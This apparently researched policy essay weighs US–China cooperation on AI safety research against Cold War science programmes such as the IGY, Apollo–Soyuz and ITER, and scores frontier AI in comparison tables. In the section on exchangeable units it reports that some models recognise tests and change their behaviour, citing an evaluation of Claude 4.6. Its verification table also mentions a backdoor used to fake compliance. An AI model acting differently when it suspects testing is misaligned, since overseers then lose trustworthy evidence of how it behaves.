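|---|---|---|
| Verification: ways to confirm a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing its training used | It mostly confirms claims and adds little to a system's abilities | Inspectors learn about chips and security, or a backdoor lets one side fake compliance |
| Protocols: agreed procedures, such as rules for reporting incidents | They mostly codify what all parties already know | States push standards that favour their own firms |
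| Infrastructure: shared computers and testing software | Researchers can compare and build on one another's work | Partners use the computers to build more powerful models, or tamper with them |
| Evaluations: tests of what a model can do | Testing measures a system without directly improving it | Some testing techniques also improve performance, and tests of weapons knowledge involve secrets |

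Bucknall and colleagues consider verification and protocols the least challenging areas for cooperation, though they do not advise against cooperating in the other two areas they discuss. They give the instruction to "think step by step" as an example of a sensitive testing technique. Testers use it to find out how well a model can perform, and some developers now build it into their products.

The analysis covers the risks of cooperation but not the benefits, so the area it rates safest may not be the most useful. A framework in Issues in Science and Technology weighs a project's joint gains against its chance of causing a political quarrel. It predicts small gains where knowledge is mature and larger ones where neither country has a clear lead. By this standard, protocols look safe but likely to bring modest gains, while verification looks more valuable because the field is young. For example,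 formal verification, which uses mathematics to prove that a program meets its specification, cannot yet handle large language models.

A safe research topic can also become dangerous. According to the same framework, some advances in solid-earth physics could help in designing missile guidance. This could happen faster in AI, since a method for checking a model might uncover an ability that its developer did not know about. Rivals can separate safety from power in some areas of AI research, but they would have to keep checking that the two remain separate.

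### A unit that rivals can exchange and count

The World Data Centers counted the pieces of data that each side sent, so each government could see whether the other was still taking part. Model weights could not serve this purpose, because anyone who receives a copy has the product itself. Test results, evaluation methods and incident reports are more plausible things to exchange and count.

Of the data that AI research produces, test results look most like geophysical readings, but they are less stable. Rendall and colleagues write that AI "escapes easy counting", unlike planes or missiles. According to Bengio and colleagues, a score can depend on the tools and memory a tester gives the model, and some models can now recognise a test and change their behaviour. When the evaluation firm Apollo Research tested Anthropic's Claude 4.6, the model mentioned the possibility of a test so often that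 Apollo concluded the results were not reliable evidence of the model's alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend.

A common reporting format would help. Bengio and colleagues want testers to record the version of the system, its environment, the task, how they drew out the system's abilities and how they defined success. CSAGI's guides served a similar purpose for the IGY. But two laboratories that used the same format could still be measuring how well a model recognises tests.

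Evaluation methods are easier to share. Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Project Moonshot are software for testing models, and the safety institutes used both in a pilot exercise. A Chinese laboratory could run the same kind of software on its own models and keep the results to itself. The exchange of testing practices that Bessent expects would be of this kind. But after a government had shared a method, there would be no regular flow of data to show that it was still cooperating.

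Incident reports could provide that flow, because governments could count them every month. Bucknall and colleagues note that countries would first need a common definition of an incident, and rules on what to report and to whom. Existing public databases rely on news articles, so they miss incidents that companies keep private. The reports would also be hard to check. A seismologist could compare a foreign report of an earthquake with her own records, but outsiders rarely know about an accident inside a company. A country that reported honestly might also look more careless than one that did not. Incident reports are still the best candidate, and the channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September could become a place to collect them.

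### Backing from leaders

The US–Soviet space agreement produced a joint flight while Washington and Moscow both wanted one, but Reagan let the agreement lapse in 1982. Support for AI talks in 2026 is recent, and some of it is known only from Bessent's account of private conversations. It may also depend on the United States staying ahead. In The Daily Signal's May report *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, Bessent said he did not think there would be discussions with China if China were leading. He wanted to build in American practices and values "and then roll those out to the world".

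The Baruch Plan, an American proposal of 1946, would have given an international body control of dangerous nuclear activities. Hatz cites a study by Boudreaux and colleagues, who concluded that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. They expect China to judge AI proposals similarly if these would preserve one country's advantage.

Small research programmes need less from political leaders. The IGY began without a summit, and scientists now work together without one. Bucknall and colleagues report that since 2017 American researchers have co-written AI safety papers with researchers in China more often than with those in any other foreign country, although most American papers in the field have no foreign co-author.

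Programmes can also change form when relations sour. Issues in Science and Technology reports that US-Chinese work on carbon capture has alternated between joint projects and separate but coordinated ones. A parallel programme on AI safety could survive a quarrel in this way much more easily than a shared laboratory could.

### Distant profits

AI companies are already competing for customers, whereas in 1958 no company stood to lose sales when governments published their fusion research. Bengio and colleagues report that revenue from frontier models grew by more than 400 percent in a year, and that AI investment in 2026 is on course to exceed the annual output of one of the world's 30 largest economies.

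Profit can also be a reason to cooperate. Bengio and colleagues describe doubts about reliability and security as a leading obstacle to adopting AI agents, so every developer could sell more if researchers reduced those doubts. Employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft contributed to the 2026 list, as did employees of Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance.

Bengio and colleagues say that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to use them. Commercial competition may therefore be a smaller obstacle to agreeing on research than to applying its results.

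### Enough time

Seven years passed between the dinner at James Van Allen's house and the start of the IGY, and 21 between the Geneva summit and the ITER agreement. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, who estimated a 50 percent chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. If negotiations for an AI laboratory began in 2026 and took as long as ITER's, they would also end in 2047. Experts' timelines have shortened quickly since the survey, and many now expect such systems within a decade. Sceptics answer that even brilliant ideas take time to get through procurement and production.

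Measurements of recent progress do not settle the question. One widely used benchmark, run by the research group METR, sorts software tasks by how long they take a skilled person, then finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, METR estimated that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024, but about every seven months since 2019. Over one year, the length would grow about 17 times at the faster rate and 3 times at the slower one. Over seven years, it would grow about 4,000 times at the slower rate and more than 400 million times at the faster one, which is not a credible forecast. METR has also warned that its current tasks cannot reliably measure models beyond 16 hours.

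The uncertainty matters less for small projects, which the Cold War rivals could organise quickly. Apollo–Soyuz flew three years after the summit that approved it. In 1988 American and Soviet teams measured a nuclear explosion together three months after their governments agreed to the experiment. The 2026 Singapore list came out in July, after researchers met on 18 and 19 May.

Hatz's review also contains an argument for starting safety research early. Toby Ord, who studied the Manhattan Project, found that Soviet spies obtained its key ideas despite strict secrecy. If AI secrets leaked as quickly, a leading company that postponed safety research until it was close to a dangerous system would have little time to do it before rivals caught up.

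### Agreement that the problem is real

In the 1960s both superpowers could see the danger of an unauthorised nuclear launch. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes the success of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, to scientific consensus on the risk, the availability of substitutes for the harmful chemicals, and financial help for poorer countries. It adds that AI develops faster, involves more kinds of organisation and gives countries a more immediate competitive reason not to cooperate.

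Many AI scientists agree on research priorities, and the 2026 Singapore meeting drew more than 100 people from 13 countries. Political leaders are less united. At the Shenzhen meeting, Xi called on both countries to prevent AI security risks, according to a Chinese state news agency account repeated in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Trump told an audience there that the technology was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements", according to VOA. He also opposed any "globalist regulation".

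Joint research can begin with less agreement than regulation requires. Seismologists from both blocs spent years improving the exchange of earthquake records while their governments disagreed about a test ban. They needed to agree only that the measurements were worth having. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that there are still no concrete scenarios showing how an AI error could start or prolong a war. American and Chinese researchers could similarly develop such scenarios together without first agreeing on how likely such a war is.

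### How much the precedents can prove

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reply to pessimists that the Cold War shows substantial cooperation between rivals is possible. They cite Bucknall and colleagues, whose historical examples are all cases in which cooperation took place, so they show that it can happen but not how often. The Baruch Plan, Kennedy's joint Moon flight and the 1958 network of detection stations were also proposed during the Cold War, but were never carried out.

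A better method is to compare successes with failures. Jeffrey Ding did this in a study, described by Hatz, of when the United States did and did not share nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. He found that complexity and trust mattered. A government can explain a simple device at little risk, but sharing a complex one requires close technical work that may expose secrets. This is discouraging for AI verification, because many of the proposed tools are complex.

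It is also hard to tell whether cooperation improved relations or followed from them. Politics usually changed first. The Soviet Academy joined the IGY after Stalin's death, the 1972 agreements came during détente, and the ITER talks began after Gorbachev took power. The WCRP began in 1980 and the seismologists held their first trial in 1984, both bad years for US–Soviet relations, so joint research can continue through a political freeze, but neither programme ended it. Issues in Science and Technology makes the narrower claim that scientists who had worked with the other side later helped their governments through difficult negotiations, including those over Iran's nuclear programme. This is plausible, but the scientists' contribution is hard to separate from that of diplomats.

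Hatz notes that scholars of nuclear history acknowledge similar limits. Nobody can rerun the Cold War without its science programmes, there was only one nuclear age, and the surviving records may be biased. The programmes compared here are not independent tests either, because the same two rivals led nearly all of them. The seven conditions also come from those programmes, so the fact that the programmes fit them proves little.

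Critics of nuclear comparisons are usually thinking of weapons control. Hatz reports their doubts about an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which has had trouble enforcing its own rules and monitors physical materials, not software. A released model also has no close nuclear equivalent, because its owner cannot take back the copies. Mauricio Baker argues that governments could avoid some of these difficulties by checking computer chips.

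These objections apply less to the IGY, whose members wanted to measure the Earth and had no weapons to count. But the IGY's measurements did not change the Earth's magnetic field, whereas AI developers change their models in response to tests. Hatz adds that AI is developing so quickly that the most useful historical comparison may change before scholars have finished analysing it.

The table below compares the main programmes with frontier AI. The entries are judgements, and several of them changed during a programme's life.

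| Condition | IGY | Weather and climate | Apollo–Soyuz | Nuclear test detection | Fusion and ITER | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object outside the rivals' secrets | Yes, except rockets | Mostly, but less so for oceans | Partly | No, but measurable from outside | Yes, after 1958 | No, except open models and public incidents |
| Research separable from power | Partly | Mostly | Mostly | Yes | Mostly, for magnetic fusion | Partly, best for verification and protocols |
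| Unit to exchange and count | Yes, station records | Yes, daily observations | Partly, drawings and tests | Yes, seismic readings | Yes, measurements, then components | Not yet; incident reports are closest |
| Lasting backing from leaders | Enough for one programme | Yes, mostly through agencies | Until the flight | Intermittent | Intermittent | Recent and partly verbal |
| Distant profits | Yes | Mostly, until the 1990s | Yes | Yes | Yes, until recently | No |
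| Time to organise | 7 years | 6 years to found GARP | 3 years | 20 years of joint design work before the 1996 treaty | 21 years to the agreement | Unknown; small projects take months |
| Agreement that the problem is real | Yes | Yes | Partly | On detection, but not on a ban | Yes | Widespread among scientists, partial among governments |
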